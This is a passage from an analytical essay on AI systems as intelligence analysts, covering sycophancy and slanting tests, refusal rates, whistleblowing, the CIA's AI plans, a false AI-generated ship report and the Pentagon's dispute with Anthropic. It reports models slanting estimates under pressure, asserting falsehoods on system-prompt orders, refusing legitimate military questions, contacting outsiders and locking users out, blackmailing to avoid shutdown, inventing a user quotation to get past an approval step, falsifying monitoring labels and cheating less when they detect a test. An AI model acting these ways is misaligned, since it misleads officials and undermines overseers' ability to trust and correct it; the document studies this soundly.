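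A refusal may also matter less when the AI has answered many other questions. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, had 599 people judge an AI's replies to 18 general-knowledge questions. The AI refused zero, two or four of the questions, and half of its other answers were false. On a five-point scale, satisfaction with a refusal that gave no reason averaged about 1.2. Giving a short reason, such as that the AI had found conflicting information, raised the average to 1.9 when the AI refused twice but made no clear difference when it refused four times. People were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, even though they rated the false answers less accurate than the true ones.

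But the refusals did not lower the overall rating of the AI, which combined warmth, competence, trust, usefulness and intention to use it again. The exception was people with a high need for cognitive closure, meaning a strong dislike of unresolved questions. They rated an AI that never refused 0.41 points higher than one that sometimes did. Officials facing a deadline may have the same preference, whatever their usual temperament.

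Participants also did not think that an AI that sometimes refused gave more accurate answers than one that never did. Kent hoped that analysts who put credibility ahead of influence would eventually get both, but the AI that sometimes refused had no chance to build a track record in this experiment, because participants gave their ratings before learning which answers were false.

The reason for refusing may matter as well. The AI in this experiment said that it lacked information or had found conflicting information. Nahar and colleagues also cite an experiment by Pasch in which users rated an AI substantially lower for refusing on ethical grounds. An AI analyst that declines to overstate a case could truthfully say either that the evidence does not support the claim or that the claim would mislead readers. The first reason might lose it less goodwill, but confirming this would require a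 direct comparison.

### Hedging

Nahar and colleagues summarise earlier experiments on hedging, which had mixed results. People had less confidence in an AI that used phrases such as "I'm not sure, but...", and relied on it less. They did not necessarily react badly to uncertainty from human advisers, and an adviser who was more confident about some predictions than others could seem more expert.

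People are right to rely less on a doubtful answer, so the first finding counts against hedging only if they also stop relying on the AI's sound answers. The wording may matter too, because "I'm not sure" expresses doubt about the adviser, while "likely" expresses doubt about the event. An analyst who assigns 60 percent to one forecast and 90 percent to another also shows the varying confidence that made some human advisers seem expert. This favours giving specific probabilities over a general apology for uncertainty, but officials who read such estimates every week may react differently from the public.

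Definite answers can influence people even when wrong. In another experiment that Nahar and colleagues describe, an AI playing a character invented answers to 52 percent of questions that had no answer, and people accepted those answers more than half the time. An AI analyst that hedges honestly may therefore persuade people less than a source that is confidently wrong.

### When trust and influence separate

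Cheng and colleagues found a similar gap when they told some participants that a reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. Participants trusted the supposed human more, rated the reply higher and were more willing to return. But the flattering reply affected their view of the quarrel about equally in both groups.

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tried to reduce trust. They had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict with an AI that always took their side. Some saw a banner above the chat warning that the AI might agree with them even when they were wrong. The warning slightly reduced moral trust, meaning belief in the AI's integrity, by 0.18 standard deviations and the stated likelihood of returning by 0.15. It had no reliable effect on how far people thought they were in the right or on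 their willingness to make amends, although the experiment could not rule out a very small one.

People can evidently distrust an adviser and still be influenced by its opinion. A standing notice that AI-written assessments may contain errors could therefore make officials trust the system less without protecting them from a slanted paragraph. A caveat attached to a particular claim might work better, because readers would know what to doubt, but the banner experiment did not test one.

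In most of these experiments, willingness to return rose and fell with trust and satisfaction, but changes of opinion followed a different pattern. If officials behave the same way, frankness would reduce an analyst's influence mainly by reducing access, and a frank analyst whom officials still consulted might be about as persuasive as an agreeable one. The access calculation would then need a higher chance that bluntness ends the relationship, but not a lower chance that it changes the decision. This fits Medina's worry that detached analysts lose their readers. However, the participants had agreed to hear the adviser out, whereas an official can stop reading after the first sentence.

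The evidence on whether people return to an adviser is also weak because it consists mostly of stated intentions, such as whether they would use a chatbot again, and people often fail to do what they say they will. None of these experiments followed participants for weeks to see whom they consulted.

### An AI that might report the user

There is even less evidence on escalation. No experiment seems to have directly tested whether people confide less in an AI that might report them. The closest evidence comes from interviews about private life.

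In *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026), six people described telling AI assistants about their disabilities more freely, or with less effort, than they told other people. One gave an assistant everything unfiltered "because it's a robot". Three others told assistants less than they would tell a person they trusted, because they worried about the company that stores and can reuse the conversations. One of the three said they could be cautious because they had other help, including a spouse and a paid service. Participants in a field study of health advice, *Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility* (2026), told a computer system things they would not normally have been comfortable sharing with other people, such as a relative's death. They mainly said that the system did not judge them and that sharing with it had no social consequences.

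Both groups seem to have reacted to what might happen after they spoke. If so, people would have less reason to be open with an AI analyst that could report a conversation to an inspector. Officials could also tell it less because, like the interviewee with a spouse and a paid service, they have other people to ask. In laboratory experiments with human co-workers, people cooperated less with a colleague who they knew had reported misconduct.

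None of this shows how much an official would hold back. Some officials may already assume that someone records what they type, in which case a reporting rule would change little. Researchers could measure the effect directly by giving two groups of officials the same AI and the same planning exercise. They would tell one group that conversations stay private and the other that the AI reports requests to slant an assessment, then count how many relevant facts each group discloses.

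### Why officials may react differently

One user's satisfaction with an AI analyst is a poor guide to what a ministry will do. Officials usually deal with analysis through a staff, and an aide who dislikes a frank paper can keep it from the minister, so an AI analyst could lose access without the minister ever objecting. Aides can also protect a frank analyst, since they may share the blame when a minister repeats something false in public. The person who finds the system irritating may also not be the one who decides whether to renew its contract.

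Rivals make mistakes more harmful. A participant who preferred a false answer to a refusal suffered no harm from it, but if a minister uses a false claim in a meeting, another department may contradict it, which would give the minister a reason to value the adviser who had refused to write it. Rivals can also make honest advice less welcome, because they can quote a written caveat against the minister.

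Public commitments probably make disagreement harder to accept. People who debated plastics with a chatbot could change their minds without explaining themselves to anyone, whereas an official who has announced a policy would have to defend the change to legislators and reporters. If Rovner is right, such an official may want the assessment to persuade others, and may already know that it overstates the case. An analyst who was frank with that official would then be less likely to change the decision, and more likely to lose access, than an adviser who was frank with Cheng and colleagues' participants, who had at most to apologise to someone they knew.

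Most of these experiments also ended before anyone could find out whether the adviser was right. Analysts and officials may work together for years, and events settle some of their arguments, as they did in favour of the State Department's intelligence bureau after the invasion of Iraq. To find out whether an AI analyst could regain trust in the same way, researchers would have to let officials choose between a frank system and an agreeable one over many months, as both systems' forecasts proved right or wrong.

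## Tests of how AI models respond to requests to slant

Current AI models resist some pressure to slant and yield to other pressure, depending on who applies it, how they word it and what the honest answer would be. No published test seems to involve a model writing an intelligence assessment for an official who wants a particular judgment. The evidence comes instead from exam questions, statistical work, political questions and staged scenarios, and much of it concerns models that newer ones have replaced.

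### How researchers measure yielding

In the simplest tests, researchers ask a model a question and then push back on its answer. *Benchmarking and Mitigating Sycophancy in Medical Vision Language Models* (2025) applies pressure, such as a stern correction from a supposed expert, only after the model has answered correctly, so any change is a mistake. When researchers also push back on wrong answers, a change may be an improvement. *PARROT* (2025) describes SycEval, an earlier test in mathematics and medicine, in which the overall rate of sycophancy was near 58 percent but most changes were from wrong answers to right ones. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) therefore focuses on "regressive" changes, from right to wrong.

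*Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) adds the requirement that a model's answers change when the evidence changes, as well as staying the same under pressure. It pairs each question with two sets of evidence that point to opposite answers, and applies three levels of pressure from someone claiming authority. Suppose one file shows a rebel movement losing ground and another shows it holding on. A model that predicts collapse from both files is useless even if it resists all pressure, but it would pass a test that measured only resistance.

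Many questions that officials ask have no known correct answer against which to check a model's response. ELEPHANT, a test of social advice used in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, avoids this problem by using 1,591 pairs of accounts, each pair describing a quarrel from both parties' points of view. A model that tells both parties they were in the right is just agreeing with whoever is speaking.

*Poli-Bias* (2026) applies a similar idea to international conflicts. It changes only the user's stated nationality, keeping the facts and the task the same. For each model, it makes three comparisons of 256 pairs of answers: a user from the aggressor against one from the target, and each of these against a neutral user. A pair scores +1 if the analysis moves towards the user's country, −1 if it moves away and 0 if it does neither. Of the published designs, this is the closest to a test of intelligence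 analysis, and a ministry could adapt it by replacing the user's nationality with a minister's known opinion.

### How often models yield

*Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) compares five kinds of pressure on models that read images as well as text. Simply stating an answer was the most effective. It pulled the reasoning of the most resistant model, Gemini-3-Flash-Preview, towards the user's answer in 31 percent of cases, and that of the least resistant, GPT-5.4-Mini, in 79 percent. Expressing strong conviction generally had the least effect. If officials' requests work the same way, a minister who mentions in passing that the rebels are finished may slant an AI analyst's report more than one who insists on it.

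How often a model gives way also depends on the type of pressure. In the tutoring test in *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026), Claude 4.5 gave way to appeals to authority in 14 to 24 percent of physics exchanges, but to social and emotional pressure in at most 7 percent. *PARROT* describes a set of tests, Syco-bench, in which models' scores for different kinds of sycophancy had correlations below 0.3. A ministry would therefore learn little from an AI analyst's general sycophancy score about how it handles pressure to change a forecast.

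Models can also respond to unstated preferences. Researchers have often found that AI models lean left on political questions. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) traces part of this to models guessing who is asking. When the prompt identified the questioner as a conservative Republican, the answers shifted strongly towards that person's side. Pillar described something similar in human analysts, who learn from policymakers' speeches what those policymakers want. An AI analyst inside a ministry usually has plenty of clues about its readers, so removing the minister's opinion from a request might not be enough to prevent slant.

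In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), people who consulted a model made more accurate choices on average when a question had a right answer, even though the model was measurably sycophantic.

### Tests closer to an analyst's work

*Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) studies estimates from data, which are closer to an analyst's work than exam answers are. When a request made the user's goal clear, models shifted their estimates away from the true effect and towards the result the user wanted. Even a model that resisted a user's openly stated belief could do this, so ordinary sycophancy tests might miss the problem. The finding supports the commanders who hid their plans from their own intelligence officers, because knowing the goal was enough to shift the estimate.

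More capable models were more susceptible. But more capable models are not necessarily more sycophantic in every way. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than its predecessor. The two results concern different behaviors, since a model can stop praising its users and still slant the estimates it gives them.

*AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) tested whether Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, two systems that write and run their own code, could reproduce the results of published studies. Some prompts pushed them to try different statistical methods until one confirmed the expected finding. These prompts did not lower the systems' overall accuracy, and Codex's rose from 62 to 74 percent, perhaps because the prompts also made it more persistent.

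The slanted prompts did harm in the tasks where data or code was missing and the right response was to say that the result could not be reproduced. Claude Code said so in all of these tasks under ordinary prompts but in only 70 percent under slanted ones, and Codex fell from 90 to 60 percent. This failure is worrying for an intelligence service because the correct assessment is often that the evidence cannot settle the question, which is seldom what a minister hopes to hear.

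Sometimes a model does give the caveat. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) quotes Claude explaining that it had not led with its most striking result because choosing the best of about 30 attempts "would overstate the evidence". A reader who knows about the 30 attempts can discount the result. But the paper warns that this does not make Claude resistant to selecting results, because a model can decline to lead with the best result and still let the data influence its choices earlier in the analysis.

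A model can also change a report's tone without changing its numbers. *Reporting Under Pressure* (2026) treats factual and tonal sycophancy in statistical reports as separate problems. This distinction matters to Betts's rule about packaging, because a test that checks only whether the probability stayed at 30 percent would miss a model that buried that figure in the report.

### Pressure from standing instructions

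A ministry can apply pressure through the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before any user writes to it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports the company's tests of a new model with two versions, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. It suggests that resisting pressure from users and resisting pressure from the system prompt are different skills.

Mythos 5.1 was less sycophantic overall than earlier Claude models in about 4,100 staged sessions, in which one AI played the user and another scored the results. But it was less honest than other recent Claude models on 904 prompts from MASK, a test in which researchers first find out what a model believes and then press it to contradict that belief.

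Anthropic attributes the decline to Mythos 5.1 complying more often with system prompts that told it to assert something false, such as that the moon landing was a hoax. Its written reasoning described the claim as false but "low-harm". A model might treat a false claim about a war as more harmful. But a sentence that slightly overstates how well sanctions work could also seem harmless if the model hasn't been told what decision depends on it. In that case, telling the model more about the policymaker's plans might make it more careful.

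Anthropic also used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into ordinary language. It applied the tool mostly to transcripts from an early version of the model that had already been flagged by monitoring, and found cases where the model internally represented a caveat as important but left it out of the answer. Anthropic does not say how often this happened. Such omissions would look like soft politicization, except that an inspector might be able to find the missing caveat inside the model, which is impossible with a human analyst.

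### Needless refusals

An AI analyst that turns down legitimate work loses trust without protecting anyone from a slanted assessment. FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues tested 31 public models on 221 questions written by US Army veterans in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026). They counted a reply as a deflection if it changed the subject or was too general to answer the question. The table shows results for four models, in percent. Two rows add up to less than 100 because a few replies were blank or said the model lacked the information.

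| Model | Answered | Deflected | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7 | 6.2 | 25.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42.4 | 3.0 | 54.6 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 39.2 | 12.8 | 45.1 |
| GPT 5.2 | 4.2 | 0.6 | 95.2 |

These rates are higher than an ordinary user would see, because the veterans chose realistic questions that they thought a model might refuse. FitzGerald and colleagues also work for a company that sells military models, so they have an interest in showing that general models refuse too often. The deflections still matter, because a vague answer can leave an official unaware that anything is missing.

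Other tests give much lower refusal rates. In *WARBENCH* (2026), a test of military decisions, Claude Opus 4.6 refused 8.1 percent of prompts, Gemini 3.1 Pro 10.3 percent and GPT-5.4 Pro 18.4 percent. In *ARMOR 2025* (2026), a test based on military doctrine, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 refused almost nothing. But DeepSeek R1, which answered more of the veterans' questions than any other public model, refused questions in nine categories of doctrine. One Qwen model refused questions about the law of neutrality, an ordinary subject for an analyst writing about a war between two neighbours. A ministry would need to test a system on the ministry's own questions, because a model's reputation and its rank on other tests predict little about what it will refuse.

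*WARBENCH* concludes that refusal rates are unrelated to how well models follow the laws of war. Its published figures support this less clearly, because the larger models both refused more often and followed the laws better, and size could explain both. Either way, refusing is a poor sign of good judgment. The smallest Llama model refused only 1.5 percent of prompts but scored 31 percent for compliance with the laws of war, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 92 percent.

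Newer models may refuse less often. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, which came out in September, reports that the model rarely refused harmless requests in the company's standard tests. In separate tests of computer-security work, it helped with legitimate tasks more often than any other model compared, but it also refused malicious ones the least often. Reducing needless refusals may therefore also reduce necessary ones.

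Filters separate from the model can also stop it from answering. Anthropic's filters on Fable 5.1 can pass a request about biology or cybersecurity to an older model, so an official asking about a neighbouring country's biological weapons programme might get an answer from a different system than the one the ministry tested.

### Reporting to outsiders

In May 2025, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 described staged tests in which the model found evidence of serious wrongdoing by its users. When a system prompt urged it to take initiative and it had access to tools such as email, it sometimes locked users out of computer systems or wrote to the press and the police. In one example, it tried to alert regulators to falsified data from a drug trial. Anthropic warned that such behaviour could go wrong if a model had incomplete or misleading information.

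Anthropic now counts this as a fault. Its tests of Mythos 5.1 score the model on "whistleblowing", which the company defines as unprompted leaking to expose wrongdoing, and on contacting third parties without the user's approval. Lower scores are better on both. Each score is an average over roughly 4,100 sessions, most of which gave the model nothing to report, so it does not show how often the model would contact an outsider when it did see a crime.

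These scores also do not separate correct reports from false alarms. No developer seems to have published the share of innocent requests that its models would report, although that figure matters most to an official deciding whether to confide in an AI analyst. If one request in a thousand were a real attempt to slant the analysis, and a system reported 90 percent of those and 1 percent of honest requests, then out of 100,000 requests it would report 90 real attempts and 999 honest requests. About eleven of every twelve reports would be false alarms.

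A report also needs an accurate record of what the official asked for. When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Fable 5.1, it found a case in which the model needed a user's approval before deleting something and supplied a quotation the user had never written. The company says such workarounds occurred in less than 0.01 percent of the responses it monitored. But a single invented quotation from a minister in a complaint about politicization could end the ministry's trust in the system.

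An Anthropic research index describes 2026 case studies in which leading models from several developers assisted fraud, falsified labels meant for monitoring other AIs, and coached whistleblowers. A model that never contacts an outsider may still err by helping with the wrongdoing or by encouraging a person to report it.

### What developers tell their models to do

Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 and the late-2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec are published rules for how the companies' models should behave. Under both, a model may add caveats, flag or refuse, but may not escalate on its own initiative.

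Anthropic asks Claude not to tell even white lies, to give its real opinion instead of a welcome one, and to state how confident it is. Anthropic does not count arguing one side at a user's request as lying. OpenAI tells its models that the facts in an answer should not depend on how the user phrases the question. *Pressure, What Pressure?* has a similar first requirement. Either company's model could therefore write the strongest case that a rebel movement will collapse, which Davis's rules also allow, as long as it did not present that case as its own judgment.

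OpenAI and Anthropic differ on who can relax the rule against lying. OpenAI lets users relax it, but not the businesses that build products on its models. This protects the user. But an official who requests a slanted assessment already knows it is slanted, and it misleads the people who read it later. Anthropic deals with this more directly by telling Claude not to deceive third parties on behalf of the people it works for.

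Both companies want models to refuse openly. A model need not give its reasons, but it should not produce deliberately weak work and present it as its best. That rules out the vague partial answer that participants liked best in Zheng and colleagues' experiment.

Anthropic accepts that reporting severe misconduct to outsiders could in principle be right once a model has tried everything else. For now it tells Claude to rule this out, because Claude's judgment is not good enough, mistakes could do great harm and society has no arrangements for receiving such reports. Claude may still report through a channel that someone with the proper authority has set up for such concerns. OpenAI tells its models not to pursue whistleblowing as a goal unless someone instructs them to. Under either set of rules, an AI analyst would report a request to slant only if the ministry, or another body with authority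 over the system, had decided in advance what it should report and to whom.

### Whether training carries over to new settings

Written rules help only if training makes models follow them in situations it did not cover. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied this with fictional dilemmas in which older models had behaved badly, such as by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. According to Anthropic's post of the same title, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in up to 96 percent of trials, while every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has avoided it completely.

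The most useful training material, in which a model advises a user facing an ethical dilemma, was quite different from the test. *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, a summary of the work, reports that this material was as effective as about 28 times as much text imitating the test. In another comparison, training on good responses lowered the blackmail rate from 22 to 15 percent, and including the ethical reasoning behind those responses lowered it to 3 percent. Training on cases like the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

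Good conduct can therefore carry over to new settings, but the most obvious training may not make it carry over. A developer who trains a model not to flatter people in conversation cannot assume that it will also stop slanting its estimates. Nobody seems to have trained a model on the reasons for honest analysis and then tested it on assessments that someone wanted slanted.

Further training by a ministry or contractor could also weaken what the developer taught. In a separate project on automating this kind of training, Anthropic did not test whether the improvements lasted through extensive further training on other tasks. But some trained habits, including unwanted ones, are hard to remove. After FitzGerald and colleagues' company adapted an open OpenAI model for military work, the model still refused 96.7 percent of the veterans' questions, compared with 97.0 percent before.

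A model may also behave better because it has recognised a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a November 2026 experiment in which Claude Fable 5.2 could complete a task by cheating. It cheated in 34 percent of attempts, but in only 7 percent when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the task measured its behaviour. The same sentence barely changed the rate for Fable 5.1, which fell from 57 to 53 percent. This was a quick experiment on one task, but Anthropic's own figures also suggest that models are becoming more aware of tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43 percent of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 showed signs that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this affect a choice, compared with 35 percent for Mythos 5.1.

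Anthropic had already run an experiment, described in a passage Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, in which researchers suppressed that model's internal signs of recognising a test. Some kinds of misbehaviour rose modestly, especially obeying harmful system prompts. Published scores may therefore overstate how well models in daily use would resist a ministry's instructions to slant their analysis. A ministry could get a better measure by mixing test requests into a system's ordinary work.

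## AI analysts in use and refusals by their suppliers

The CIA plans to build AI assistants into its analysts' software. Keenan writes in *Benefits and Risks of CIA Moving to AI-Assisted Intelligence Analysis* that the assistants will help draft judgments, test conclusions, sort incoming data and flag trends, and that people will review the results. Michael Ellis, the agency's deputy director, discussed the work in spring 2026 at a conference of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington research group. Liberty Nation News, an opinion site, reports that he called AI a co-worker and said it had written an intelligence report.

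Keenan makes a weaker claim, that the agency has produced at least one product with AI assistance. That assistance could take very different forms. An analyst might decide from her own reading that a rebel movement is losing ground, then have the assistant turn her notes into a page. Or she might ask the assistant what the reports show and edit its answer. An agency could call both products AI-assisted, but in the second case the assistant picks the conclusion, so its slant can enter before the analyst has formed her own view.

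Using an assistant to test a conclusion carries a different risk, because the analyst has to show it her draft, and showing a model an answer can be enough to bias it towards that answer. The assistant could end up approving whatever she wrote instead of challenging it.

Keenan describes the plan as keeping a human analyst between the AI and the policymaker. In Kent's terms, the assistants are organisationally distant because they belong to the analysts' own service. Their information about policymakers' aims comes only from the documents and the analysts, but there can be a good deal of it. To make a draft more relevant, an analyst who has heard the minister's opinion may include it in her request, and so unintentionally pass the pressure on to the AI.

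Human review is the main protection in this arrangement, and the CIA's ambitions could weaken it. Developments Today's *The CIA is describing a future of hybrid human-AI intelligence work* notes that the agency also talks of "teams of AI agents", and predicts that analysts may spend as much time directing machines as writing. An analyst who approves thirty drafts a day will probably check each one less closely than an analyst who writes three.

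CIA director John Ratcliffe has said that the agency "simply can't afford to wait for a risk-free approach to emerging tech" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA will take 'smart risks' and 'course correct' as it adopts AI*). Ratcliffe also retracted or ordered revisions to 19 past intelligence products. To get human analysts to change their tone, a director would have to persuade or frighten a great many of them, whereas a change to an AI assistant's standing instructions would reach all its users at once.

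### How intelligence officers describe the change

The CIA's journal, *Studies in Intelligence*, has published bolder ideas, though these are their authors' views and not the agency's. *Emergent Intelligence* (Grunspan, Smith and VanderVeen, December 2025), by a retired CIA officer and two of the agency's strategists, proposes that teams of officers and AI systems should shape what adversaries do as well as report on it. The paper describes three phases. AI would first take over repetitive tasks while officers checked its output. It would then become a collaborator that combines many sources and generates new data to fill gaps. Finally, it would be a "strategic partner" that monitors world events, helps plan influence operations, and finds and exploits chances to change an adversary's behaviour. People would keep oversight and make the final decisions.

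If an agency fills gaps in an assessment with generated data, policymakers have to know which facts the agency observed and which a model supplied. What the agency doesn't know about a foreign government may be the most important thing it can report.

The last phase goes well beyond what Kendall asked for. His analyst would explain what grain shipments could change. The kind of team Grunspan and colleagues propose would also plan the shipments, watch the effect and adjust. The people best placed to notice if the shipments failed would then be those who had planned them, and Kent expected people in that position to become advocates.

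An AI system might have no pride in its plan, but it would have information about what result everyone wanted. In the tests of statistical work described earlier, that information was enough to move models' estimates towards the desired result.

Grunspan and colleagues rely on officers' ethical judgment to keep the teams in check. They also want the teams to act quickly within their missions "without needing to escalate decisions". The officer who approves a step could therefore belong to the team that proposed it, with no outside review. Grunspan and colleagues acknowledge the technology's limits and call for research, and they report no trial of the idea.

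Russo (2026), in *Emergent Intelligence or Emergent Advocacy?*, objects that this vision blurs the line between analysis and advocacy. He cites ODNI's guidance that intelligence should inform decisions without recommending policy, and the American analytic standards, which forbid shaping analysis for advocacy. He does not object to AI that improves the handling of sources, clarifies uncertainty or tests assumptions, but he fears that AI will become an excuse to redefine intelligence as a means of intervention.

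The CIA has always run covert operations alongside its analysis, so its interest in influencing foreign governments is not new. Russo's objection applies most strongly to giving both jobs to one team. It applies less strongly to analysts who point out what the United States could change, because they are supposed to address "opportunities for action" under the same standards. An analyst can explain what grain shipments would probably do, leave the decision to a policymaker, and let a colleague with no stake in the shipments judge whether they worked.

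Two other articles in the journal start from the customer's needs. In *AI and expertise*, Martin (a pen name) describes intelligence as delegation. Policymakers rely on an intelligence service to see and hear for them because they cannot sit in on another government's meetings or inspect its missiles. They also delegate "sense-making" because they lack the capacity to work through everything that spies, satellites and intercepts bring in.

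This idea fits either Kent's or Kendall's view, since a policymaker can delegate to someone down the corridor or in another building. But AI could weaken half of Martin's reasoning, because a system that digests thousands of reports in seconds gives policymakers some of the capacity they lacked. They would still need the agency's sources, but might think they could do without its analysts.

Schlickenmaier, a former senior CIA analyst, argues in *Software-Defined Intelligence* that rapid progress in AI increases the pressure for radical change to meet customers' demands. He warns that the intelligence community could become obsolete "before it knows it", and proposes new investments and policies to prevent this. Medina gave much the same warning in 2002, when analysts were competing with raw reports. But if customers can judge an answer only by how sensible it seems, as in Prendergast's model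 of yes-men, an agency that competes to satisfy them will be tempted to agree with them.

### The false report about a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the American war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated across the US military wrongly stating that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The claim came from an AI chatbot. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode for CNN in September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

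An analyst at Special Operations Command used AI twice to produce the report, according to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), which retells CNN's account. The analyst first gave a chatbot intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with intercepted communications from classified databases and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI to put the finding into the standard format of an official intelligence report, and sent it out. It is unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial product or one built for the government.

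The military prepared to intercept the ship. Two of Lillis and Cohen's sources said armed personnel were getting ready to board it, and two said planes were already in the air. Just before the operation, officials examined the report more closely, learned that a chatbot had identified the cargo and found that the identification was wrong. They called the operation off, as The Straits Times reported in *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). One source told CNN the report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war". CNN's sources were anonymous, and CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying.

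This was an error, and nothing in these accounts suggests that anyone had asked for a particular answer. With a war against Iran under way, the analyst could have been expecting nuclear parts and phrased the question accordingly, but only a record of what the analyst typed could settle that. The case is therefore poor evidence about politicization, though it shows how an unsound judgment can spread.

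Kent and Kendall both worried that policymakers would ignore analysts' papers, but this report was highly influential. Ynet reports that military decision-makers are used to treating reports in the official format as reliable, presumably because trained people have usually weighed the sources. Using AI to format the finding may have done as much harm as using it to identify the cargo, because the same sentence would have looked more like a guess in a chat window.

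A one-line caveat that a chatbot had identified the cargo, and that nobody had checked, might have stopped it much sooner. The caveat would have pointed readers to the exact claim that officials later found to be wrong.

Caveats get lost, though. In late February 2026 an American missile struck a school in Iran and killed an estimated 120 children. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites a *Los Angeles Times* report on the investigation, which found two central failures: the military had missed an intelligence analyst's note that the building was a school, and its computer systems did not share information with one another. The analyst had done the job properly, and an AI analyst that writes honest caveats would not help either if the people and software further along still failed to pass them on.

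After CNN's report, three senior Democratic senators asked the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, and the new DNI, Jay Clayton, to give inspectors general unrestricted access to both cases. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) notes that the senators' material does not independently establish what went wrong in either case. In the ship case, inspectors who obtained the analyst's prompts and the same version of the chatbot could ask it the question again, with and without mentioning nuclear weapons.

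### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

There seems to be no public case of a government dropping an AI analyst because it refused to slant an assessment. The closest case is a dispute in early 2026 between the Pentagon and Anthropic over military use of Claude. Anthropic would not remove its limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, so the Pentagon cancelled the contract and turned to OpenAI, as Desmarais reported in *AI on the battlefield* (2026).

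Hegseth had published a strategy in January to speed up the military's adoption of AI, and the Pentagon wanted suppliers to accept any lawful use of their models. That month the Pentagon and Anthropic argued over whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down a hypothetical intercontinental missile heading for the United States. According to a defence official's account carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the Pentagon's technology chief raised the question and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied in effect that the Pentagon could call and the company would work it out. Anthropic called this "patently false" and said it had agreed to let the military use Claude for missile defence.

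On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label intended for suppliers through which an enemy might sabotage military systems. Within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon.

Anthropic sued, and on 26 March a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked Trump's order and the designation, finding that the government had probably retaliated against the company for its public criticism. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a similar designation under a separate law. Together, these interim rulings let the Pentagon keep Anthropic out of its contracts while other agencies could continue using Claude.

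Anthropic plainly lost access by refusing, but that was a company's refusal over contract terms, which differs in several ways from a model declining to overstate a rebel movement's weakness. A company negotiates terms before anyone types a request, and they cover every request of a given kind, while a model declines one request at a time because of its training. The official can then rephrase the request or drop it. Anthropic's two limits also concerned what the military did with Claude, not what an assessment could conclude. A contract that allowed every lawful use could still leave the Pentagon with a model that would not lie.

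It is also unclear how much of the quarrel was about the limits themselves. OpenAI said that its own agreement ruled out domestic mass surveillance and required human responsibility for the use of force. Critics doubted that the wording was as strict as Anthropic's. But if the two companies' terms were at all similar, the Pentagon may have objected mainly to a supplier that insisted on making the final decision. The missile story supports this reading, whichever version is true, because the official was alarmed at the idea of having to ask permission in an emergency. An official with a meeting in ten minutes might react similarly if an AI analyst unexpectedly declined to finish a paper.

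The dispute also bears on the earlier calculation about ten offices that share one AI analyst, in which honesty was worth the risk only if one offended official could not cancel the system for everybody. The dispute was with a single department, but it led to an order covering the whole federal government, and many of the people who lost Claude, or nearly did, had no complaint about it. The court in San Francisco limited the damage more quickly than a dismissed human analyst could usually hope for.

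Claude's usefulness also delayed its replacement. The war with Iran began the day after Trump's order, and press reports linked Claude to the military's work in it. A department can sign with another supplier in an evening, but rebuilding the tools its staff depend on takes longer. An agency that relied on an AI analyst every day would probably keep it for a while after an unwelcome answer, though the agency could use that time to look for a more agreeable replacement.

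### When policymakers ask the AI themselves

Some policymakers already put questions to chatbots without going through an analyst. In August 2025 Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told a newspaper that he often used ChatGPT and the French chatbot Le Chat for a second opinion. In March 2025 the British government released records showing that Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, had asked ChatGPT why small businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on. Neither man was looking for an intelligence assessment, and Kristersson's spokesman said the prime minister entered nothing sensitive.

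Government access to such tools has also grown. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a service that offered Google's Gemini to about three million military and civilian staff. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a national-security website, assumes that decision-makers now have AI-generated insights on demand. But there is little public evidence on whether ministers who have access to a chatbot consult it instead of reading an assessment.

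Long before AI, officials bypassed analysts by reading raw reports themselves. The volume of reports limited how much they could do this, and AI removes much of that limit. In the case of the Chinese ship, the chatbot had searched classified databases and produced a confident answer. A commander with the same tool could have got that answer directly, with no written report for anyone else to question.

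Leaders' direct use of chatbots would probably replace some kinds of analysis more than others. Leaders who want an assessment to persuade other people, as Rovner describes, need an intelligence agency's name on it, because a chatbot's opinion would persuade few senators. Private advice is easier to replace, and it gives an analyst the best chance of changing a leader's mind before the leader commits to a position in public. A private exchange with a chatbot also lacks the footnotes in which other agencies disagree, like the State Department's dissent on Iraq, and may leave no record for later investigators.

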